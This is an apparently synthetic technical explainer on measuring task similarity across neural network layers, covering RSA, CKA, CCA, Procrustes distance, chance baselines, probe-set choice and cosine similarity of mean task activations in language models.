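# Comparing tasks by the similarity of their representations across the layers of neural networks

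## Tasks, layers and what is being compared

Layer-wise task comparison estimates how similarly a neural network represents two tasks. A researcher runs the network on both tasks, records the numbers it computes at each layer, and scores how closely the two sets of numbers agree. The scores help engineers choose a trained network as a starting point when labelled data are scarce, and decide which tasks should share layers in a network that does several jobs. Interpretability researchers use them to find where a language model represents two languages, or two kinds of problem, in similar ways. A task can be as broad as estimating depth from a photograph or as narrow as adding the hundreds digits of two numbers. The method takes little computation compared with training on one task and measuring the effect on the other. The results are hard to interpret, however, because researchers use the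 word "similarity" for several different experiments and draw different conclusions from it.

### Layers, activations and probe sets

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. For a given input, the list that layer l outputs is the activation vector, or representation, of that input at that layer, and each entry is the output of one neuron. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) stack these vectors into a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. Some work looks at the columns instead. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) treat a neuron as the vector of its responses across a whole dataset, and a layer as the space that those vectors span. "Representation" on its own usually means the row.

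Current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the natural thing to record is the residual stream. The model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each. Every layer adds two updates to that vector, as the formula in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \Delta_l^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_l^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

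The attention update brings in information from other tokens, while the feed-forward update works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's original embedding and everything earlier layers have written, an idea central to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Because all layers read from and write to the same space, a researcher can find a direction at one layer and follow it through the others, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) points out. Convolutional image networks, whose layers often differ in width, have no such shared space.

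Because each token has its own vector, researchers also have to choose how to represent the whole prompt. Some use the last token's vector. *LinguaMap* (2026), a study of where language models process different languages, averages the vectors of all the tokens in a prompt, because the same sentence breaks into different numbers of tokens in English and in Spanish. Averaging hides differences between tokens. Other studies record neurons inside the feed-forward block instead of the residual stream, and there is no reason to expect scores from those neurons to match scores from the stream.

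The probe set is the set of inputs on which a researcher records activations, and any similarity score depends on it as well as on the network. Dwivedi and Roig (2019), in *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, used 500 randomly chosen indoor photographs. *Language Unalignability* (2026), which compares languages rather than tasks, used up to 100 million tokens of web text for most of its languages. For Yami, a small language of Taiwan, it used only about 335,000 tokens, taken from the model's own training data. A low score between Yami and English might therefore reflect either the language or the kind of text, and the study acknowledges that it cannot separate the two.

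### Three experiments under one name

Whether a measure is valid depends on whether the inputs are paired and whether the coordinates are shared. Inputs are paired if each recording for one task has a definite counterpart for the other. Coordinates are shared if any given entry, such as entry 17, refers to the same thing in both vectors.

In the first case, each task has its own network, and all the networks receive the same inputs. Dwivedi and Roig used this setup with networks from Taskonomy, a collection of over four million indoor images with labels for 26 vision tasks. Vandenhende, Georgoulis and colleagues (2019) also used it in *Branched Multi-Task Networks*. Because every network processes the same photographs, their representations can be paired exactly, image by image. However, the coordinates of one network's representation do not correspond to those of another's. Raghu and colleagues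 trained two small networks on the same toy problem from different random starting weights and plotted the most active neurons of each. The plots looked unrelated, but after a linear transformation aligned the two layers, their leading directions were nearly identical, up to a sign. A neuron-by-neuron comparison would have missed this similarity.

Comparing separate transformers neuron by neuron is unreliable because, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues observe, one can rotate the whole residual stream, rotate the matrices that read and write it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The individual coordinates do have special significance in trained transformers, which *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes to Adam, a common training algorithm. The comparison is still unreliable, because the axes could be special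 in both networks but come in a different order. Comparisons between separate networks therefore need measures that rotation doesn't change, such as representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compare how each network arranges the same inputs relative to one another. These measures also work for networks of different widths.

Networks trained separately can differ in their representations because of their random starting weights as well as their tasks, even when they share an encoder architecture and a set of images. Dwivedi and Roig's argument that any such difference can only come from the task is therefore a little too strong. When Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) compared networks trained on two image datasets in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, they averaged over ten networks of each type. The similarity between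 two networks trained on the same task is the natural baseline for judging the similarity between two trained on different tasks.

Copies of one pretrained network, each fine-tuned on its own task, are an intermediate case. The copies can receive the same probe set, so their responses can be paired by input. Their coordinates start out identical and drift during training. After light fine-tuning, a given coordinate probably still means much the same in each copy, but this isn't guaranteed, so anyone using cosine similarity should first check how far each copy has moved from the original. RSA and CKA avoid this problem because they don't require the coordinates to match.

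Some papers on fine-tuning compare weights instead of activations. In these papers, a "task vector" is usually the change that fine-tuning made to the weights, whereas other papers use the term for an average activation. *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities* (2025) computed cosine similarities between task vectors from fine-tuning on a group of language-understanding tasks. Nearly all of the similarities were low, and they showed no structure among the tasks. The study then used measures based on the models' predicted probabilities.

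Experiments with large language models usually run one unchanged network on different prompts. Because the weights are the same, the activations share exactly the same coordinates, and cosine similarity is a sensible choice. The prompts are usually unpaired, however, since no particular addition problem corresponds to a particular sentence for translation. Researchers therefore average the activations over many prompts for each task and compare these mean task activations. RSA and CKA are not valid for unpaired prompts. A program will still return a number if the prompts are matched in file order, but the number will change when one task's prompts are shuffled.

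Careful design can restore the pairing. *LinguaMap* feeds a model the same prompts in English and in another language and compares each pair. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) matches sums by a shared step. For example, 154+635 and 137+611 both require 1+6 in the hundreds column. At layer 15, among the neurons that serve the units digit, sums with the same units step had an average cosine of 0.84. Randomly chosen pairs of sums averaged 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The shared step therefore raises the similarity by about one and a half standard deviations, but most of the similarity is also present between randomly chosen sums.

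| Experiment | Inputs paired? | Coordinates shared? | Suitable measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks, one per task | Yes, with a common probe set | No | RSA, CKA and other measures that ignore rotation |
| Fine-tuned copies of one network | Yes, with a common probe set | At the start, less surely after training | RSA and CKA; cosine similarity after a check for drift |
| One unchanged network, different prompts | Usually not | Yes | Cosine similarity of mean task activations; RSA and CKA only with paired prompts |

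### The depth profile

Every measure gives one score per layer, s(l), for the similarity of two tasks at layer l. The scores from the first layer to the last form the depth profile of the two tasks, which can be plotted as a curve. With more than two tasks, each pair has its own curve. For N tasks and D layers, the results fill a D by N by N table, in which the entry A(l, i, j) is the similarity of tasks i and j at layer l. Vandenhende and colleagues build this table, with D as the number of places where they choose to measure, which need not include every layer. For a set of street-scene tasks, they measured after each of the four blocks of a ResNet-50, a standard image network.

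Here is an invented example with three tasks and four layers.

| Layer | Tasks A and B | Tasks A and C | Tasks B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

Each row condenses a 3 by 3 matrix. The matrix for layer 2 has ones on its diagonal, because every task is perfectly similar to itself, and it contains 0.75, 0.62 and 0.40 twice each, because the similarity of A to B equals that of B to A. N tasks therefore give N(N−1)/2 distinct scores per layer. Dwivedi and Roig compared 20 tasks at five depths, which gives 950 scores. To reduce this many scores, people use an aggregation, which is any rule that turns a profile into a single number. In the invented table, A's average similarity is 0.60 to both B and C, even though A and B begin almost alike and end far apart, while A and C stay moderately similar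 throughout.

### Four meanings of "similar tasks"

If a profile is high at every layer, the simplest explanation is that the tasks have similar inputs. For example, deciding whether a film review is favourable and deciding whether it gives away the ending are different tasks on the same texts, so a network's activations on the two will be similar. This is the first explanation to rule out when comparing tasks in one unchanged network, because a shared prompt format or vocabulary can raise the cosine by itself. Comparing separate networks on a common probe set reduces this problem, because the inputs are the same for every pair of tasks and cannot explain why one pair scores higher than another.

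In a stronger sense, tasks are related if they need similar features of the input. Vandenhende and colleagues define two tasks as strongly related if networks trained on each one alone rely on a similar set of features. Comparisons of representations come closest to this meaning. The survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an earlier method, by Lu and colleagues, which instead treats tasks as related when the same examples are easy or hard for both. Tasks can share hard examples without needing similar features, since blurred photographs may be hard for two tasks that depend on quite different features of sharp ones. Vandenhende and colleagues report that grouping tasks by features works better than grouping them by difficulty.

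Engineers often want to know instead whether training on one task helps with another. This is called transfer, and unlike the similarity scores above, it has a direction. Training on task A may help with B more than training on B helps with A, and a symmetric table of scores cannot show this difference. Transfer can also be negative, meaning that forcing unrelated tasks to share layers may lower performance. Measuring transfer directly requires training on pairs of tasks, so the amount of training grows with the square of the number of tasks. Twenty tasks make 380 ordered pairs, whereas comparing representations requires only the twenty trained networks. Similarity would therefore be a convenient substitute for transfer, but whether it is a good substitute is an empirical question.

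The strongest claim is that the network performs both tasks by the same mechanism, meaning the same causal steps from input to output. Recordings alone are not enough to establish this. Klabunde and colleagues note that representations that seem similar can still lead to different outputs, and that two models can behave alike even when their representations differ. *Do All Individual Layers Help?* (2026) comes closer to testing for causes. It intervenes on one layer of a vision-language model at a time and records the change in a task's accuracy, which gives each task a vector with one entry per layer. Tasks that draw on related abilities had similar vectors. However, two tasks can depend on the same layer even when that layer performs different computations for each.

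Apart from the resemblance of the inputs, similarity between tasks depends on the network. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026) estimated the distances between tasks separately for a range of models, based on how much the parts of each model contribute to its output. Agreement on which tasks were close was fairly good among models from the same architecture family, but substantially lower across architectures. A claim that depth estimation and edge detection are similar is therefore incomplete unless the network is specified.

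### Origins in neuroscience

The idea of comparing arrangements instead of raw activity came from neuroscience, where mismatched coordinates are a worse problem because nobody knows which unit of a computer model should correspond to which channel of a brain scan. In *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed avoiding the need for this correspondence by recording how dissimilar each pair of stimuli is within the brain, doing the same within the model, and comparing the two tables. By 2016 Cichy, Khosla and colleagues, in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, were computing such a table over 118 images for every layer of a deep network and comparing each with human brain recordings. In machine learning, Raghu and colleagues compared layers across networks and across stages of training in 2017, using a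 method based on canonical correlation. Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA for the same purpose in 2019, drawing explicitly on the similarity tables from neuroscience. That same year, Dwivedi and Roig applied RSA to networks trained on different tasks, which they described as the first use of RSA to relate tasks. They suggested that the scores might show where a shared network should branch, and Vandenhende and colleagues built their branching method on that suggestion.

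## Comparing how networks arrange the same inputs: RSA and CKA

Suppose a researcher shows the same 500 photographs to two networks, one trained to estimate depth and the other to detect edges. At any layer, each network yields a matrix of activations with one row per photograph and one column per neuron. Because the neurons in one network do not correspond to those in the other, RSA and CKA both start from a square table for each network, which records how its responses to each pair of photographs relate. The researcher can then compare the tables entry by entry, since the entry in row 3 and column 8 concerns the same two photographs in both.

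### RSA step by step

To compute an RSA score, the researcher records an activation matrix X for one network and Y for the other, and measures the distance between every two rows within each matrix. The researcher then writes out each network's distances as a list, in the same order, and correlates the two lists. A table of distances is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, so n inputs give n(n−1)/2 distances, or 124,750 for 500 photographs. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, write the score as

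$$\text{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho_s\big(\text{distances within }X,\ \text{distances within }Y\big)$$

where ρ_s is Spearman's rank correlation. This correlation depends only on the order of the distances, so it doesn't matter if one network's distances are all ten times larger. A score of 1 means that both networks put the pairs of photographs in the same order, from most alike to least alike.

RSA can use different distances, and the choice affects its invariances. Euclidean distance stays the same when all the activation vectors are rotated or have the same vector added to them. Cosine distance also stays the same under rotation, but adding a vector can change it. Some studies use one minus the Pearson correlation between two activation vectors. Rotation generally changes this distance, because the correlation subtracts each vector's average over the neurons, and that average depends on the axes.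 RSA is therefore safe for comparing separate networks with Euclidean or cosine distance, but less so with correlation distance.

### Linear CKA step by step

Linear CKA uses inner products where RSA uses distances. It first centres each activation matrix X by subtracting each neuron's average over the inputs. The entry for inputs i and j in the table XX′ (the prime marks a transpose) is then the inner product of their centred activation vectors. This entry is positive if the two inputs move the activations away from their average in similar directions, and negative if the directions are opposite. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two networks' tables, with each table treated as a list of n² numbers.

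Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives the numerator. Kornblith and colleagues show that the same number comes from comparing neurons instead of inputs:

$$\langle XX',\,YY'\rangle=\text{tr}(XX'YY')=\|Y'X\|_F^2$$

The Frobenius norm, written with the subscript F, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The right-hand side is therefore the sum of the squared inner products between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other. Dividing by the lengths of the two tables gives

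$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y'X\|_F^2}{\|X'X\|_F\,\|Y'Y\|_F}$$

The second form saves memory when there are many inputs. For 50,000 inputs and layers of 1,000 neurons, it needs matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 instead of 50,000 by 50,000. The score is 1 when the two tables of inner products are proportional, and 0 when no neuron in one network covaries with any neuron in the other. Rotating a representation, shifting it or multiplying all its values by the same positive number doesn't change the score. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a nonlinear version, which can give more weight to small distances than to large ones. The two versions gave similar results in most of their experiments, so they used the linear one by default.

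### An example with four inputs

For example, four photographs might each have two features, X and Y. X is 1 for an indoor scene and −1 for an outdoor one. Y is 1 for day and −1 for night.

| Photograph | X (indoor or outdoor) | Y (day or night) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Indoor, day | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Indoor, night | 1 | −1 |
| 3. Outdoor, day | −1 | 1 |
| 4. Outdoor, night | −1 | −1 |

Both columns already average zero. If one network's only neuron responds as X and another's only neuron responds as Y, then Y′X = 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the CKA between the networks is 0.

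A network with two neurons, one for each feature, can be written [X, Y]. Its neurons' inner products with X are 4 and 0, so the numerator of its CKA with X is 4² + 0² = 16. The denominator is 4 for X times √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.66 for the two-neuron network, which gives a CKA of about 0.71. By symmetry, its CKA with Y is the same.

Suppose next that the first neuron responds three times as strongly, so that the network's representation is [3X, Y]. Its CKA with X is 144 / (4 × 36.2) = 0.99, and its CKA with Y is 16 / (4 × 36.2) = 0.11. The network has lost no information about Y, since the second neuron still shows without error whether a photograph was taken by day or night. But the score with Y has fallen from 0.71 to 0.11 because the other feature became larger.

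The same thing happens with any number of neurons. One can split each representation into its principal directions, which are uncorrelated patterns across the inputs, each with a certain variance. If λ_i and u_i are the variances and unit-length patterns of the first network, and μ_j and v_j are those of the second, then

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

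In CKA, two matching patterns contribute to the score in proportion to the product of their variances. In [3X, Y], the indoor–outdoor pattern has nine times the variance of the day–night pattern, so it dominates the score. A high score means that most of the variance in both networks comes from the same distinctions between inputs. Two networks can have the same features and still get a low score.

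Two networks can get a high score even when one lacks a feature the other has. The network with X alone scores 0.99 against [3X, Y], although its activations don't distinguish day from night. This sensitivity to a few large directions also explains how researchers have changed CKA scores drastically while barely changing what a network computes.

Kornblith and colleagues chose this property deliberately. Networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar high-variance directions, and gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. They argue that a feature's size is therefore meaningful and that a measure should respond to it. Raghu and colleagues made the opposing argument for SVCCA, that the next layer can undo any invertible linear change. A layer reading [3X, Y] needs only a weight three times larger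 on the second neuron to treat the features equally. Both arguments have some force for comparing tasks. Variance probably partly reflects what training on a task emphasised, but the output may still depend on a small feature.

### CCA, Procrustes distance and neighbour overlap

People who accept the second argument usually use canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds the weighted sum of neurons in each network that makes the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until it has as many pairs as the narrower layer has neurons. A common score is the average of these correlations. Invertible linear transformations don't change this score, even if they stretch some directions and shrink others. In the example, CCA gives [3X, Y] a perfect score of 1 with X and with Y.

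Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure with this invariance gives the same score to every representation whose neurons span all n dimensions available with n inputs. With four photographs, centring leaves only three dimensions, so a layer with three linearly independent neurons can reproduce any pattern over the photographs, and its CCA score with any other layer is 1. This is a problem in practice because many layers have more neurons than a typical probe set has inputs. SVCCA reduces the problem by first discarding low-variance directions, but this makes variance matter again.

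Procrustes distance, by contrast, allows only rotations and reflections. The researcher looks for the rotation Q that brings one representation as close as possible to the other, and reports the distance that remains:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_Q\|XQ-Y\|_F$$

If the layers differ in width, one can add columns of zeros to the narrower layer's matrix. Researchers usually centre both matrices and scale them to length 1 first. The squared distance is then 2 − 2s, where s is the sum of the singular values of X′Y. These values measure how strongly the two networks covary along each of their shared directions. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that CKA sums the squares of these values, whereas Procrustes sums the values themselves. Directions with large singular values therefore dominate Procrustes less than they dominate CKA.

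Neighbour overlap is calculated by finding each input's k nearest neighbours in each network and taking the share that the networks have in common. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes this as comparing the identities of neighbouring samples instead of their distances. Two networks can have perfect overlap and still disagree completely about which distant groups of inputs are most alike.

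The table lists the invariances and the scores for the example. The similarity for Procrustes is s after centring and scaling.

| Measure | Changes that leave the score unaltered | [3X, Y] with X | [3X, Y] with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distances and Spearman correlation | Rotation, shift, uniform scaling | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, shift, uniform scaling | 0.99 | 0.11 |
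| CCA, average correlation | Any invertible linear change, shift | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes similarity | Rotation, shift, uniform scaling | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Neighbour overlap with k = 1 | Rotation, shift, uniform scaling, and anything else that preserves each input's neighbours | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In their survey (journal version 2025), Klabunde and colleagues list six groups of transformations that researchers may want a measure to ignore: reordering the neurons, rotation and reflection, uniform scaling, shifts, invertible linear changes, and the last two combined. They recommend first deciding which of these changes don't matter for the question, then choosing a measure that is invariant to exactly those. A measure with too little invariance makes equivalent networks look different, and one with too much hides real differences. When comparing two tasks, researchers have to decide whether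 a small feature should count as present. If it should, CKA is the wrong measure, or at least not sufficient.

### More dimensions than inputs

Two unrelated representations can have a high CKA if there are too few inputs. For example, X and Y could be matrices of independent random numbers, each with n rows (one per input) and p columns. Each diagonal entry of XX′ is a sum of p squares, so it is about p. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of p terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so its typical size is only √p. The same is true of YY′. When p is much larger than n, the diagonal dominates both XX′ and YY′, and each is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. Their cosine similarity then approaches 1, although the diagonal entries only compare each input with itself.

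Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximate formula for this null baseline. When both matrices have width p, it reduces to

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{p}{p+n+1}$$

For layers of 2,048 neurons, the baseline is 0.80 with 500 inputs, 0.17 with 10,000 and 0.02 with 100,000. Murphy and colleagues checked the effect by comparing a random 1,024 by 1,024 matrix with other random matrices that had 1,024 rows and 10 to 250,000 columns. The ordinary score rose as the second matrix gained columns, while a corrected version stayed near zero.

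Real activations are not independent random numbers. A few directions usually carry much of the variance, which lowers the baseline. One can express this with the participation ratio, γ = (Σλ)² / Σλ², which is 1 if a single direction has all the variance and p if p directions share it equally. Suppose one shuffles the rows of one matrix, so that its responses no longer belong to the right inputs. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the ordinary CKA is exactly

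$$\frac{\sqrt{\gamma_X\,\gamma_Y}}{n-1}$$

with both ratios computed on the recorded inputs. Two layers with a participation ratio of 20 therefore have a baseline of 0.04 on 500 inputs, whether they have 100 neurons or 10,000.

This matters for a depth profile because the participation ratio can change from layer to layer, and in convolutional networks the width changes too. A curve may rise with depth only because its baseline rises. Murphy and colleagues found such a case when they compared two image networks with brain recordings from people viewing the same pictures. Ordinary CKA increased over the layers of both networks, even after the researchers shuffled the brain data. In the functional MRI recordings, the correctly ordered data scored only slightly higher than the shuffled data.

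Debiased CKA removes this baseline. Kornblith and colleagues proposed it in an updated version of their paper, using an estimator from earlier statistical work. One computes each table of inner products from the activations, sets its diagonal to zero, and replaces every other entry a_ij by

$$\tilde a_{ij}=a_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_l a_{il}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_k a_{kj}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l}a_{kl}$$

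The debiased score is the cosine similarity of the two corrected tables. Removing the diagonal excludes each input's comparison with itself, and the other terms of the correction centre the tables without reintroducing the bias. Debiased CKA averages about zero for unrelated representations and can be negative. In the example, X and Y have an ordinary CKA of 0, while two unrelated single features would average 1/3 on four inputs. X and Y therefore overlap less than chance would predict, which is why their debiased score is −0.5.

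On the brain data, Murphy and colleagues obtained debiased scores near zero for shuffled and random recordings. With the recordings in the correct order, the functional MRI scores were small but positive, and early visual areas matched early network layers best, as previous studies had reported. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found a similar contrast in language models, where adding random noise to the representations raised ordinary CKA but not the debiased score. One would expect ordinary CKA to rise if noise spreads variance over more directions.

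The usual correction, debiased CKA, accounts for having too few inputs but not too few neurons. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that debiased CKA is too low when researchers record only some of the neurons. If both representations have a participation ratio of 100 and researchers record 100 neurons from each, a true similarity of 1 comes out as about 0.5 under the paper's approximation. The paper offers an estimator that corrects for the sampling of both inputs and neurons. In an artificial network, researchers can record every neuron in the layer, so the problem arises mainly when they subsample neurons to save memory.

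Neighbour overlap has a simpler baseline. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that, with k neighbours and n inputs, unrelated representations overlap by k/(n−1) on average, whatever their width. For ten neighbours among 500 inputs, that is about 0.02. They also use shuffling to calibrate any measure, including scores from a search for the best layer.

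Even after debiasing, CKA gives more weight to directions with higher variance. Repeating the four photographs a thousand times would almost eliminate the chance baseline, but [3X, Y] would still score 0.11 with Y.

### How researchers test the measures

Nobody knows the true similarity of two trained networks, so a similarity score cannot be checked directly. Early comparisons of measures relied on plausible requirements. Kornblith and colleagues, for example, tested whether a measure could match each layer to the corresponding layer of a network trained from different starting weights. In 2021, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt proposed using behaviour as the standard, so that a good measure should give a lower similarity to two representations if they support classifiers with different accuracy. The researchers tested three measures on networks with different random seeds and on representations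 they had altered by hand. The measures differed in whether they detected these changes, and Procrustes did well overall.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets covering images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether similarity falls as networks differ more in behaviour, measured by accuracy in one test and by predictions in the other. Three others compare networks trained in different ways. For example, some networks learned from correct labels and others from random ones, and some were given a shortcut, an artificial feature that reveals the label. Networks trained the same way should score as more similar than networks trained differently. The last test checks whether layers within a single network score as less similar the further apart they are.

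No measure performed best across language, images and graphs. Linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, where neighbour-based measures did best. RSA did not stand out in general.

The shortcut test bears most directly on whether two tasks rely on the same features. With a ResNet-18 on photographs, CKA separated the groups perfectly, with the maximum score of 1.00. With BERT, a language model, on film reviews, it scored only 0.38, and the best of all 24 measures scored 0.64. So two language networks can be designed to rely on different features without any of these measures reliably detecting the difference. CKA's first place for language is relative to the other measures and doesn't show that its scores are dependable.

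Preprocessing can matter as much as the measure. ReSi includes two forms of Procrustes that are identical except that one first scales the matrices to the same length. On one graph dataset, the scaled form had a correlation of 0.63 with differences in the networks' predictions, and the unscaled form had one of −0.18. ReSi is also limited for depth profiles because every test except the one on layer distance uses only the last hidden layer. It offers less guidance on the middle layers, where comparisons between tasks are often most interesting.

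### How the choice of inputs changes the answer

All these tests vary the measure and keep the inputs fixed. Khaous and Wisniewski kept the measure fixed and varied the inputs, in a setting where they knew what the answer should look like. Phoneticians can place vowels on a plane using the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which they measure from a recording without a neural network. For each of 15 languages, Khaous and Wisniewski made a reference table of the distances between vowels on this plane. They then used RSA to compare the table with 27 representations, including trained speech models, untrained networks and simple spectral features. Each row stood for one vowel category and averaged all its recordings.

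They measured how much closer a trained speech model comes to the reference than spectral features do. In English the gap was 0.0545. They then recomputed it on different sets of five categories drawn from the 28 English ones. The gap differed by 0.146 on average between two such sets, more than two and a half times the original gap. Two researchers who chose different but defensible sets of vowels could easily have disagreed about which representation was better.

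The figure of 0.146 applies to sets of five categories in one language. The gap varied less across draws when there were more categories, with a standard deviation of 0.144 for five, 0.047 for twelve and 0.023 for twenty, but its average hardly changed. Some of the random sets were less varied or more varied than the vowels of any real language. Leaving those out reduced the standard deviation for five categories by about a fifth, to 0.113, which is still twice the effect.

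Rankings were more stable than gaps. The rankings of the 27 representations from two draws of fourteen vowel categories had a correlation of 0.93, but this fell to 0.54 for draws of five. Over the full set of categories, the RSA and CKA rankings had a correlation of 0.97, or 0.87 without the controls, such as untrained networks. The choice of vowels therefore mattered more than the choice of measure for small sets.

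How far this applies to tasks depends on what each row contains. When each row is a single photograph or prompt, there are no categories to regroup, and the 0.146 does not apply. Researchers must still decide which inputs to include, and Khaous and Wisniewski found that this choice can also matter. When they discarded vowels shorter than 100 milliseconds, a common kind of filter, the gap in Polish shrank from −0.047 to −0.002. They had expected to predict how much the filter changed each language's result by comparing the discarded vowels with the kept ones, but the correlation was only 0.12, so the only reliable check was to rerun the analysis with a different filter.

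### Choosing a probe set for two tasks

The four photographs show how much CKA depends on the inputs. On all four, a network that represents only whether a scene is indoors or outdoors has a CKA of 0 with a network that represents only whether it is day or night. If the probe set contains only photographs 1 and 4, every indoor scene is a daytime scene, so the two features are identical and the CKA is 1. If 40% of the photographs are indoors by day, 40% are outdoors by night, and each of the other two kinds makes up 10%, the CKA is 0.36. Debiasing cannot help here, because the features really are correlated in that set. A probe set for two tasks should therefore include inputs on which the features each task needs vary independently, even if such inputs are rare in ordinary data.

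Mixing the two tasks' datasets creates a different problem. For example, one dataset might contain street scenes and the other medical scans, and both networks might respond three times as strongly to that difference, D, as to anything else. Their representations are then [3D, X] and [3D, Y], where X and Y are the networks' other features. If D, X and Y are uncorrelated, the CKA is 81/82, or 0.99, although the networks share only the ability to tell street scenes from scans. If X and Y are also uncorrelated within each dataset, the CKA on either dataset alone is 0. It is therefore better to compute the profile separately on each task's inputs and report both curves.

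The number of inputs should be large compared with the participation ratio at every layer, and the shuffled baseline should be reported with the profile even when the score is debiased. If the rows are averages over classes or prompt templates, the results should list those classes or templates, because Khaous and Wisniewski found that summary statistics of a set explained only about a tenth of the variation in the gap.

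Every pair of tasks should be compared on the same inputs, and the whole comparison should then be repeated on other plausible probe sets. Random subsets of one collection show how much the scores depend on which examples are included, but not how the scores would change with photographs from a different source, so at least one alternative set should come from elsewhere. If the ranking of task pairs by similarity changes between probe sets, the scores do not support the claim that one pair is more alike than another.

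## Comparing task directions inside one network: cosine similarity

RSA and CKA require paired inputs, so they do not work when one language model receives a different, unpaired set of prompts for each task. Researchers instead average each task's representations into one vector per layer and measure the angle between the tasks' vectors.

### Mean task activations

The researcher first chooses a token position, usually the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to produce its answer. If h_l(x_i) is the residual stream at that position after layer l for prompt x_i, then the mean task activation of task A, and its similarity to task B, are

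$$\bar a_l=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_l(x_i),\qquad s(l)=\frac{\bar a_l\cdot\bar b_l}{\|\bar a_l\|\,\|\bar b_l\|}$$

The order of the prompts doesn't affect an average, so prompts needn't be paired across tasks, and the tasks can have different numbers of prompts. But the coordinates must match, because the inner product multiplies each entry of one mean by the corresponding entry of the other.

Because the prompts are in arbitrary order, computing CKA on the same data would be equivalent to computing it on one of the shuffles used to compute its chance baseline. The expected score would therefore equal that baseline, which depends on the number of prompts and how widely each task's activations spread, but not on whether the two tasks use the same directions.

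Averaging removes the details of individual prompts only gradually. Suppose the part that all of a task's prompts share has length 1, and the part specific to each prompt has a typical length of 2. The average of 10 prompts then still contains a random part with a squared length of 4/10, and two such averages from the same task have a cosine of only about 1/1.4, or 0.71. With 100 prompts in each average, the cosine is 0.96. A researcher can estimate this same-task cosine by randomly splitting each task's prompts in half and comparing the averages of the two halves. Two different tasks are unlikely to have a higher cosine than that.

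### Task vectors from in-context examples

An early version of the method comes from Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", in which the model has to infer the task from examples. Their task vector was the activation at the last arrow, at one intermediate layer, taken from a single prompt without averaging. They replaced the final input word, here "Corn", with an unrelated word such as "Plum" to keep the vector from depending on the word the model had to answer for.

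They then ran the model on a new word and an arrow, without examples, and replaced the arrow's activation with the task vector. Over 18 simple tasks, this preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with examples, compared with 10–20% when they had neither examples nor vector. The vector worked much less well on some tasks. Accuracy on English-to-Spanish translation in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, was 0.26 with the vector and 0.76 with examples.

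To compare tasks, Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, each from different examples and a different dummy word. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks. This comparison is sensible because the distances within a task give a scale for the distances between tasks. But the results appear only as histograms, without a summary statistic, so it is hard to tell how large the gap was. A two-dimensional t-SNE plot also placed tasks of the same category, such as translation, near one another. This is weak evidence that the model represents related tasks in related ways, because t-SNE preserves close neighbours better than longer distances, and tasks in the same category often had similar inputs (the algorithmic tasks, for instance, all used letters).

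Later work has complicated the idea of one vector per task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that inserting vectors at every arrow in the prompt gave higher accuracy than inserting one at the last arrow. Some of the information the model uses may therefore be at earlier positions, where a cosine computed at the last token would miss it. Other researchers build "function vectors" from the outputs of selected attention heads instead of the whole residual stream.

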